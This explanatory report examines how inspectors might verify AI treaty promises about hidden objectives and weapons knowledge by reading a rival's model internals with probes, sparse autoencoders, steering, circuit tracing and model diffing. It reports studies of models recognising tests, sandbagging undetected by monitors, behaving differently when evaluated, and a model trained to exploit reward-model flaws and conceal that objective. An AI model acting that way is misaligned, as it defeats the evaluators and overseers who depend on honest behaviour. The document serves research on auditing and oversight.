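# Inspecting the Internals of a Rival State's AI Models to Verify a Treaty

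## What would inspectors of a rival state's AI model be asked to confirm?

An arms control agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could limit physical things that inspectors can count, such as the chips in a data centre. It could also include promises about an AI model itself, for example that it has no secret aims or cannot teach anyone to make a nerve agent. To check these promises, inspectors would probably have to examine the model's internal workings. There is no public record of a state doing this to a rival's model.

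Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will deploy a frontier model with a hidden objective or weapons-relevant knowledge. A year later, each asks to look inside the other's model. Before the inspectors can report that the other side has complied, they need to know what they are looking at and what would count as a violation.

### What there is to look at

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. Developers produce these abilities by training the model, not by programming each one. They start with a very large set of numbers, run text through the model, and adjust the numbers slightly each time so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Further rounds of training favour the kinds of answer the developer wants. The final numbers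 are the model's weights, and whoever holds them can run, copy and alter the model.

When somebody sends the model a question, the computer combines the question with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The intermediate results are called activations. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations change.

A model's weights and activations are not labelled. An inspector who opened the weights file would see billions or trillions of numbers, with nothing marked "objectives" or "nerve agents". Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. This requires white-box access, meaning the ability to read those numbers and usually to alter them. An ordinary customer has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs. Black-box questioning is a poor way to find a hidden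 objective, because a model that has one can give an innocent answer when asked about it.

Most American frontier models are closed, while China is pursuing worldwide adoption of open-source models, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model, so American researchers can already examine many Chinese models without a treaty, but Chinese researchers cannot do the same with the leading American ones. An agreement would benefit the American side by giving it access to the models that China has not released, including any that the Chinese armed forces use.

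### What verification means

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether a state is keeping an agreement. It rarely yields proof, and governments have generally settled for confidence that they would detect a significant violation early enough to respond. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws lessons for AI from the history of nuclear verification, the first of which is to avoid worst-case thinking.

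A state's own account of its models would not be enough. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, notes that the EU, the US and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on what their systems can do, but says these reports do not replace outside oversight.

### The hidden-objective clause

No government has proposed either of the clauses that follow. They are the plainest way to write the two promises down. The promise about hidden objectives might read:

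> Neither Party shall deploy a frontier model that acts, in any circumstances, on an objective which the model does not disclose when asked.

Another of Panda's lessons is that definitions and mechanics are "really annoying (and critical)", and this sentence shows why. Read literally, it bans many things that nobody objects to. A shop's chatbot may have confidential instructions to favour the shop's own products, and a model that helps a navy plan its movements ought to conceal the navy's aims from strangers. So the clause has to specify who an objective may not be hidden from.

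If the treaty bans objectives hidden from "the model's operator," whether a model complies depends on who runs it. If a state builds a loyalty to itself into a model and then runs the model, the clause permits it, because the operator knows about the loyalty. If foreign companies run the same model, they are operators too, and they have been deceived. The inspecting state might care most about a model whose aims are clear to the government that runs it and hostile to everyone else. The clause doesn't cover that case, because it involves an objectionable policy rather than a hidden objective.

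Inspectors might also be asked to confirm where the objective came from. A developer could have planted it on purpose, or it could have arisen in training without anyone choosing it, in which case the inspected state may know no more than the inspectors. Chinese experts have raised something close to this second possibility. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at a forum in Hong Kong that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

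A state that planted a loyalty in its model has a strong reason to obstruct the search, while a state worried that its model has an accidental objective has reason to help and might want the findings as much as the inspectors do. The clause as written treats the two alike, and it holds a government responsible for a defect that it may have had no means of detecting.

The word "objective" is loose. Some models agree too readily with users, which could be described as an undisclosed goal of pleasing them or as a bad habit left over from training. A treaty lawyer would want to know which description applies, because if such habits count as objectives, nearly every model might be in breach.

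### The weapons-knowledge clause

The other promise might read:

> Neither Party shall deploy a frontier model that holds information or skills that would materially help anyone build or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

The clause's meaning depends mostly on the word "materially", since any model that has learned university chemistry helps a little. Whether the help is material depends on who receives it and what they could have found without the model. An explanation that saves a first-year student months of reading may be worthless to a professional weapons chemist, who might instead gain a lot from a hint about one difficult production step that would mean nothing to the student. Because the clause covers help to "anyone", either kind would count, which makes the threshold very low.

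Much of the knowledge also has peaceful uses. Vaccine researchers study what makes a virus spread more easily, so a model stripped of that subject would be less useful for medicine. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar problem with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. It lists specific substances for inspectors to monitor, and it also has a general ban that depends on what a chemical is intended for. Negotiators could try a similar list of topics for AI models. For nuclear weapons, though, a precise list of facts that a model must not contain would nearly be a list of the secrets, which neither side would hand over.

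The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons and laboratories that maintain them. If those laboratories want AI models, the clause forbids the ones they would find most useful. Exempting weapons laboratories would solve that problem for the two governments, but it would create a set of models that inspectors could never see, where either government could hide a violation.

### The model as it stands, or what it could become

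Both clauses leave open whether they cover only a model in its present state or also anything that someone could easily turn it into. The two differ most for weapons knowledge. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge may remain in the weights, and someone with the weights can often remove the refusals with a short round of additional training. If the weapons clause said "provides" instead of "holds", a model that refuses would comply on the day of the inspection but could stop complying within a week.

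A stricter clause would also cover what the model could become. That clause would need a limit, because any model could learn what the treaty forbids with enough further training, and even a model with no knowledge of weapons could read about them if someone gave it the documents. A rough counterpart in nuclear diplomacy is breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb, which the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep at about a year. An AI treaty could set a similar margin by stating how much further training, with how much computing power and what data, a permitted model must need before it becomes a forbidden one. Inspectors would then have to measure whether a model meets that margin.

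A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it to customers, and a government can use one that it never releases. Unless the treaty defines "deploy" to include such uses, the most capable models on either side could fall outside the definition.

### Why absence is harder to check than a number

Under both clauses, inspectors would have to confirm that something is absent. For the hidden-objective clause, this means confirming that no input the model could ever receive would bring out an undisclosed aim. One counterexample would disprove this, but inspectors could not prove it by testing because there are too many possible inputs. If a model works with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10^100 possible inputs just 20 pieces long. A billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10^26 of them. Looking inside the model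 is appealing largely because an inspector who could recognise an objective in the weights or activations might not need to find the input that triggers it.

For comparison, the New START treaty, which capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces from 2011, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The two sides exchanged data on where these were, each weapon had its own identifier, and inspectors could visit a base and check what they saw against what the other side had declared.

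Computing power can be treated similarly. The computation used to train a model cannot exceed the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time they run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second can do at most about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Inspectors who know how many chips a state has, and roughly how it uses them, can therefore set an upper limit on the training it could have done. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement based on such limits, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and track chips to check compliance. The agreement would also restrict dangerous AI research, which is much harder to count.

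The contrast has limits, because verifying a cap on missiles also means checking that no others are hidden. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, faces both tasks. It checks that declared nuclear material is where the state says it is and, in states that grant it wider access, looks for signs of undeclared material. The second task is harder, but inspectors can look for physical evidence. A secret missile has a factory, a transporter and a crew, and a secret enrichment plant draws power and leaves traces in the dust. A hidden objective in a model has no such physical signs. Training can instil one without adding any weights, so the size of the file doesn't change.

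### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, no treaty provides for inspecting AI models, and the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), citing China's commerce ministry, reports that in September 2026 they held the first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. Days later, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets the two official texts side by side, and both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China's State Council said it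 would be in November.

It is unclear what came of that. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the nearest either government has come to the subject of model inspection, and it concerns methods of testing, with no mention of access to each other's models. A week later the incident channel was still not operational, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) relayed from Reuters, and communication ran mostly through direct contact between senior officials. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

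Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that the understanding appeared in no written statement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side has explained how it would work in practice. The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), but no public account of a session that day has surfaced. In December, Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up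 meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi may meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

Definitions are a problem even for the modest incident channel. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that the two countries should align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents each must report. If officials have not yet agreed on what an incident is, they are far from agreeing on what a hidden objective is. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

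### Can anyone verify AI commitments at all?

David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump on AI, argued on Fox News in September that it would be impossible to verify whether China was honouring any AI commitment. He contrasted AI with the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press. He concluded that the United States would be foolish to bind itself, because doing so would "hand the whole ball game to China".

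Sacks's premise is too broad because it covers every possible commitment. A cap on computing power, for example, depends on chips and buildings, which inspectors can visit. Where the premise holds, his conclusion has force, because a limit that only one side observes helps the other. Two months after he spoke, a group that includes both Chinese and Western researchers started from the opposite premise. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat verification as possible for some claims once negotiators have made a broad goal concrete enough to check, though they add that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

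Other replies to Sacks rely on cryptography. An article on Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, argues that the two countries could verify compliance without revealing their secrets. One side would run an agreed program on its private data, and the other would receive the result with assurance that the right program ran on the right data. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case. This approach addresses the worry about secrecy but doesn't supply the program. If no one has a reliable test for hidden objectives, a cryptographic guarantee that the test ran correctly proves little about the model, and Sacks's doubt remains serious for the two clauses above.

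His Cold War comparison is weaker, because verification with the Soviet Union was not readily available either. The two countries signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it until 1990, largely because of arguments over whether it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite the experiment in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* as a precedent for rivals working on verification together. The scientists in 1988 had one advantage that inspectors of an AI model would lack, because both sides already agreed that they were measuring explosive yield in kilotons.

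## How do researchers read a model's internals, and what must they be given to do it?

The main reason to inspect a language model's internals as well as question it is that the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Monitoring an underground explosion doesn't have this problem, because the shaking is the same whether or not foreign scientists are measuring it.

### Why testing behaviour may not suffice

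The simplest inspection would be a test in which inspectors send the model thousands of prompts and count the bad answers. They could miss a violation if the model recognised the test and behaved well during it, if it was sandbagging (performing below its real ability), or if it misbehaved only when a particular phrase or date appeared in the input.

Models have become fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record from real use. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each of Anthropic,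 OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *EvalDetectBench* builds on a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps.

Some of this skill at telling tests from real use may be sensitivity to style. Which model wrote a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. The benchmark measures only whether a model can spot a test when asked, and during an actual test the model might never consider the question.

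To find out whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, evaluators often read its chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer, and count mentions of being tested. Li and colleagues recount that Anthropic reported a rise in such mentions from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. But a model can mention tests less often and still be better at recognizing them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified the test 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

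Some evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, published a study with OpenAI on covert actions, such as a model secretly withholding information from its user. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in this study, the rate of covert actions changed when the researchers inserted reasoning about being tested into a model's chain of thought or removed it.

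OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most recent figures on how often a leading model shows awareness of being evaluated. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its own staff's past coding tasks with Astra in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% when models first did the tasks for real. Apollo tested Astra separately, in scenarios meant to draw out deception or sabotage, and found such awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo said that, given those rates and its limited time, the little misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

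OpenAI partly addressed this worry. In its simulated coding tasks, it excluded every case where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. But this excludes only cases where a model puts its awareness into words, and the Opus figures suggest that models are often aware of a test without mentioning it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, also reports that when researchers pushed Astra to sandbag, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Because Astra was following instructions, the result shows that it can sandbag but gives little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. That limitation is less reassuring under a treaty, because a state that wants its model to underperform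 in front of foreign inspectors can give the same instruction.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Before most of these measurements existed, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor who sees only those has to guess which inputs matter and can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a harmless answer may come from a filter that someone could switch off. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

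White-box access lets auditors compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each internal number changed slightly, and use them to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. Auditors can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a dangerous ability resurfaces, and they can look for evidence that something is absent. For example, black-box tests of whether a model flatters users according to their politics can only look for examples of flattery. With the activations, an auditor could check whether any classifier can tell a conservative user from a liberal one. If none can, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers on that basis, though a better classifier might have found the difference.

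*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the strengths of black-box tests. It recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because such access shows the auditor how the system would actually behave and carries fewer risks than stronger access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access, and both positions apply to a treaty. If inspectors get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, they can see the breach without understanding the model's internals. They need more than black-box access when the tests find nothing. However, the case for white-box access depends partly on tools improving. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled up a thorough analysis of a whole model.

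### Probes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then processes them in layers, usually several dozen. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations that researchers most often study. In Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, each list has 3,584 numbers.

A probe turns one of these lists into a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

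> p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the total up or down. The probe's weights are separate from the model's own. With only three activations, h = (0.5, −1, 2), w = (1, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.4 give a total of 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77. For a well-trained deception probe, 0.77 means "probably deceptive".

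Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a deception probe on Gemma 2 9B, following a method from earlier work. They began with about 200 simple factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They ran each statement through the model twice, instructing it to pretend to be an honest person in one run and a deceptive person in the other. The researchers inserted the statement as though the model had written it, so the words were identical in both runs and only the instructions differed.

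They recorded the activations at layer 20 for each token in the statement except the last five. Leaving those out meant the probe saw "The blue whale is the" and never reached the word that makes the sentence true or false, so it had to rely on whatever the instructions had changed inside the model. The researchers rescaled the activations and labelled each list 1 (deceptive) or 0 (honest). A standard procedure, logistic regression, then found the w and b that minimise

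> −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is the label. The first part grows when the probe is confidently wrong, and the second discourages extreme weights. To score a new answer, the researchers computed p for its tokens and took the average. That average is all the probe produces, and a person has to decide how high it must be before it counts as a warning.

The researchers then tested the probe on ten sets of more realistic lies. Its mean AUROC was 0.689, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.984 on a set in which the model had clear instructions to lie, but 0.518 on one in which models deliberately underperformed. On a set in which pressure led the model to deny facts it knew, the probe scored 0.374, meaning it tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

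The information was present, since probes trained on examples from the same set as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten test sets. But across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, far more than the choice of layer or facts. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Treaty inspectors may not know which kind to expect, and they would have no real examples of the other side's hidden objective to train on.

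It is also somewhat unclear what such a probe detects. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained similar probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, and they were near-perfect on clean data. But in 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The probe scored these as high as the real lies, so it may have been detecting the instruction. On the largest model, the probe also did no better than chance when the answers came in an unfamiliar style, such as pirate speech or sarcasm. Training on a few varied styles mostly fixed this, even for styles the probe had never seen.

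Later probes use more data and more of the model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained theirs on about 153,000 labelled transcripts, using activations from six layers. Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", to which the researchers supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers. They often compared a probe's scores for the two replies, which cancels out whatever else in the conversation raises or lowers the score. In one experiment, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, one falsely, and a probe could tell the denials apart when no reader of the text could have. The probes are meant to detect only statements that the model believes are false, so they don't cover misleading answers made up of true statements.

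Probes require the fewest resources of these methods. Inspectors must be able to choose the prompts, insert text as the model's reply, and get the activations at one or a few layers. They don't need to see the weights. Once they have the activations, an ordinary computer can fit a simple probe in minutes. Most of the work is in assembling labelled examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its examples describe. Researchers who don't know what they are looking for often start with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into many components, usually called features. A single number in a list of activations means little by itself, because a model seems to store far more concepts than the list has numbers, so each number takes part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers hope that each feature will instead correspond to one recognisable thing, such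 as French text or a request for medical advice.

The input is a very large collection of activations from ordinary text. For each list x, the autoencoder computes a longer list f, perhaps 16,000 numbers where x had 3,584, and then tries to rebuild x from f. It does this by adding up one fixed pattern dᵢ for each feature, multiplied by that feature's strength fᵢ. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

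> L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for every feature in use, and because the strengths can't be negative, the cheapest way to lower it is to set most of them to zero. The number λ sets the exchange rate. If it is too low, the autoencoder copies the activations well but uses so many features at once that nobody can interpret them. If it is too high, only a few features are active and the rebuilt activations lose information. Researchers use several versions of the second term, but all of them make this trade.

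For each token, the output is a short list of active features and their strengths. Each feature has a number but no name, so a person or, increasingly, another language model labels it by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. The method is weakest for inspection at this step. A feature that responds to passages about nerve agents may also respond to pesticides, and a concept can be missing from the list because the autoencoder failed to learn it. Inspectors can check the reconstruction objectively by putting x̂ back into the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text, but they have no equally firm check on a label.

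Researchers need only activations here too, but far more of them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that training a single autoencoder on 1.5 billion tokens takes about 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports using 116 chip-hours on the older A100 for one layer of a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 352 for one layer of a model with 1.5 billion.

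The computing and storage needed grow quickly when researchers want to cover every layer. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a Google project, trained more than 400 autoencoders on all the layers of two models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and some layers of a third with 27 billion. Each autoencoder processed between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. A fifth of that would take about a week on 100 chips running at full speed, each performing 10^15 operations a second.

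Those models are all small compared with a frontier model, though researchers have trained autoencoders on larger ones, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*). If a frontier model has 10,000 activations per token at each layer, four billion tokens would produce roughly 80 terabytes of data for a single layer, at two bytes per activation, and 8,000 terabytes for 100 layers. That is too much for inspectors to carry home, so they would have to do the work on the inspected state's computers or on machines installed beside them.

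### Steering

Probes and autoencoders show what accompanies a behaviour. To find out what causes it, researchers change the activations and watch what happens. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers v to the activations at some layer while the model is writing:

> h′ = h + αv

Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector v, multiplied by a number α, to its activations. The size of α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. One common way to get v is to average the activations over many honest answers, do the same for dishonest ones, and subtract one average from the other. A feature's pattern from a sparse autoencoder can also serve as v. Researchers then compare the text the model writes with and without the change.

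Steering is one way to deal with a model that recognizes tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it studied, a linear probe could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. If the activations contain a direction for "this is a test", inspectors can steer the model away from it and repeat the test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, one of them by Anthropic, in which strengthening or removing such directions changed how safely a model behaved.

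Interpreting the results takes some judgement, because with a large enough α almost any v will make a model write nonsense or behave oddly. A person has to decide whether a change in behaviour reveals concealed behaviour or is just damage from the intervention. Comparing v with random directions of the same size helps. If the model behaves worse when inspectors suppress its awareness of being tested, that is a serious warning, though the inspected state could argue that the intervention caused the bad behaviour.

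The method takes about as much computation as running the model normally. Inspectors need permission to write to the activations during a run, which is more access than a developer would grant for a probe.

### Circuit tracing

Steering shows that a pattern of activations matters, but not how the model produced it or how it led to the answer. Circuit tracing tries to follow the computation from one layer to the next.

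Researchers can copy activations from one run of a model into another. They might run it on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then copy one component's activations from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component carried the information about the country. Repeating this for many components shows which ones carry that information. Tlaie and Farrell describe path patching, which narrows the test to particular routes between components, and causal scrubbing, which tests a finished explanation. In causal scrubbing, researchers take the activations that shouldn't matter for the behaviour if the explanation is right, replace them with activations from other inputs, and check whether the behaviour persists.

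Another approach uses transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they predict the output of a step in the model's computation from its input. A feature in an early layer adds a pattern d to the activations, and a feature in a later layer responds to a pattern e. If researchers ignore the parts of the model that move information between tokens, they can calculate the strength of the link between the two features by multiplying the early feature's activity by d · e. They can then draw these links as a graph with the prompt at one end and the answer at the other.

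The graph may have hundreds of nodes. People have to group them, label them and decide which links to ignore, and two analysts could reasonably interpret the same graph differently. The graph also covers only one prompt, so inspectors who trace how a model answers a chemistry question don't learn how it would respond to its trigger phrase.

Inspectors also need to read and alter activations at every layer of interest, and they need the weights or gradients to calculate the links. The experiments in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) took 1,000 to 1,200 hours on Nvidia's H200 chip, mostly to train transcoders and store activations. According to the paper's subtitle, many of the resulting features are "neurons in disguise", meaning units that the original model already contained.

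### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If a developer planted an objective late in training, there should be an earlier version of the model, called a checkpoint, that lacks it. Inspectors could then study what changed instead of trying to understand the whole model.

The most direct comparison subtracts one set of weights from the other. The weights come in large tables, or matrices, so the result is a matrix of differences, most of them tiny. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, rewrites this matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

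> W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the largest pattern, based on the finding that the changes in behaviour from additional training are concentrated there. Adding that pattern to the old model should make the new behaviour stand out. The method did much better than earlier ones when researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model on synthetic documents, but hardly any better when they had used transcripts.

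Researchers can also compare the activations of two versions of a model with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both versions at once. Each feature has one pattern for the old version and one for the new. A feature with a strong pattern in the new version and almost none in the old is probably something the model learned in between. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to follow a model with a billion weights through its training. The crosscoders had 16,384 features, of which about 90 to 210 were active at a time. Comparing two checkpoints took about six hours on a single A100 GPU, and comparing three took about twelve.

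With both techniques, people must still decide which differences matter. Ordinary training changes a model's tone, accuracy and willingness to refuse, so a secret loyalty would be one item on a long list of changes. Inspectors would also need the inspected state to have kept the right checkpoint and to hand over the real one. If the loyalty was present from early in training, comparing late checkpoints would not reveal it.

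When no earlier version of the model is available, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* offers a substitute that needs only the scores the model assigns to possible next words. The method compares these scores with those from a reference, which can be the same model instructed to be safe, and amplifies the differences. This may reveal words whose scores additional training had made too low for them to appear in normal answers.

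### Putting activations into words

Inspectors would prefer a method that told them in English what the model was computing. The oldest attempt, the logit lens, reuses the model's final step, which multiplies its last activations by an output matrix to score every word in its vocabulary. Researchers apply the same matrix to activations from a middle layer and read off the highest-scoring words. If the answer is "Paris" and that word already scores highly halfway through, the model has probably computed it by then. The resulting list of words is often noisy in early layers and reveals little about anything a single word can't express.

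A newer approach trains a second language model to take activations as input and describe them, or to answer questions about them such as "Is the speaker hiding something?" The output is convenient because it reads like an explanation, but the second model has learned to write plausible sentences and can produce one that has little to do with the activations. Researchers have to treat its answers as hypotheses and confirm them with another method, such as steering.

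The logit lens needs only the model's activations and output matrix, and takes almost no compute. Training a second model to describe activations in words requires a great many activations paired with matching text. Inspectors would probably have to repeat some of that training for each new model they examine, because different models encode information differently in their activations.

### What inspectors would have to ask for

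Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. Grey-box access gives auditors some internal information, such as certain activations. Full white-box access gives them everything, including the ability to copy the weights. "De facto white-box" access falls between the two and lets auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's systems without taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues say this permits every white-box technique they list, so auditors can read a model's internals without being given a copy of it. They add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documents and the results of the developer's own tests. Training data can help auditors trace a behaviour to its source, and working code can save them weeks of finding the right settings for retraining.

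These labels would be risky in a treaty because researchers use them differently. Tlaie and Farrell put sparse autoencoders and circuit methods under grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues' summary table reserves interpretability for de facto white-box access and above. A state that had promised "grey-box access" could cite whichever list suited what it wanted to withhold. Negotiators would do better to name the specific items to be provided, roughly as follows.

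| What inspectors receive | What they can do with it | Computing and time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in, answers out (black-box) | Test behaviour; question the model | The cost of running the model |
| Scores for each possible next word | Compare outputs with a reference model | Slightly more than running the model |
| Activations, to read | Train probes and sparse autoencoders | Minutes for a simple probe; roughly 12 to 350 chip-hours for an autoencoder on one layer of a small model |
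| Activations, to alter during a run | Steer the model; transplant activations | Many repeated runs |
| Weights and gradients, used on the developer's machines | Trace circuits; use the logit lens; search for inputs that cause failures | 1,000 chip-hours or more for a study with transcoders |
| Permission to retrain | Check whether a dormant ability resurfaces | Depends on the model; weeks of preparation without the developer's code |
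| Earlier checkpoints | Compare weights; train crosscoders | About six hours on one chip for a model with a billion weights |
| Training data, code and records | Trace a behaviour to its source; choose better tests | Mostly people's time |
| A copy of the weights (full access) | Any analysis of the model, at home and without a deadline | The inspectors' own computers |

Full access to a model doesn't include its training data or earlier checkpoints, so inspectors with a copy of the weights would still have to request the data and checkpoints.

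Inspectors would also need time. Apollo had three days with Astra. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, training a single autoencoder for one layer of a model with 1.7 billion weights took 29 hours on four chips, not counting the time needed to label its features. On a short visit, inspectors could run probes they had prepared in advance, as long as they had the activations needed to fit them to the model being inspected. For the slower methods, they would need weeks on site or would have to use autoencoders and transcoders that the inspected state had trained. They could check how well those tools reconstruct the model's activations, but a tool can do this well on average and still leave out the feature the inspectors are looking for.

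## Can these methods find a hidden objective?

To test these methods, researchers plant an objective in a model, train the model not to reveal it, and ask auditors who haven't been told the objective to find it. Unlike a real inspection, this exercise, called an auditing game, has a known right answer. Auditors have won such games, sometimes with tools that read a model's internals. But in the largest comparison so far, those tools did no better on average than ordinary conversation with the model.

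### Four teams and one planted goal

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Developers often train a model with the help of a reward model, an automatic grader that scores its answers. The researchers invented 52 flaws in such a grader and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit them. For example, the grader gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate whether or not it belonged. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the grader, even at the user's expense, and further training discouraged it from revealing this.

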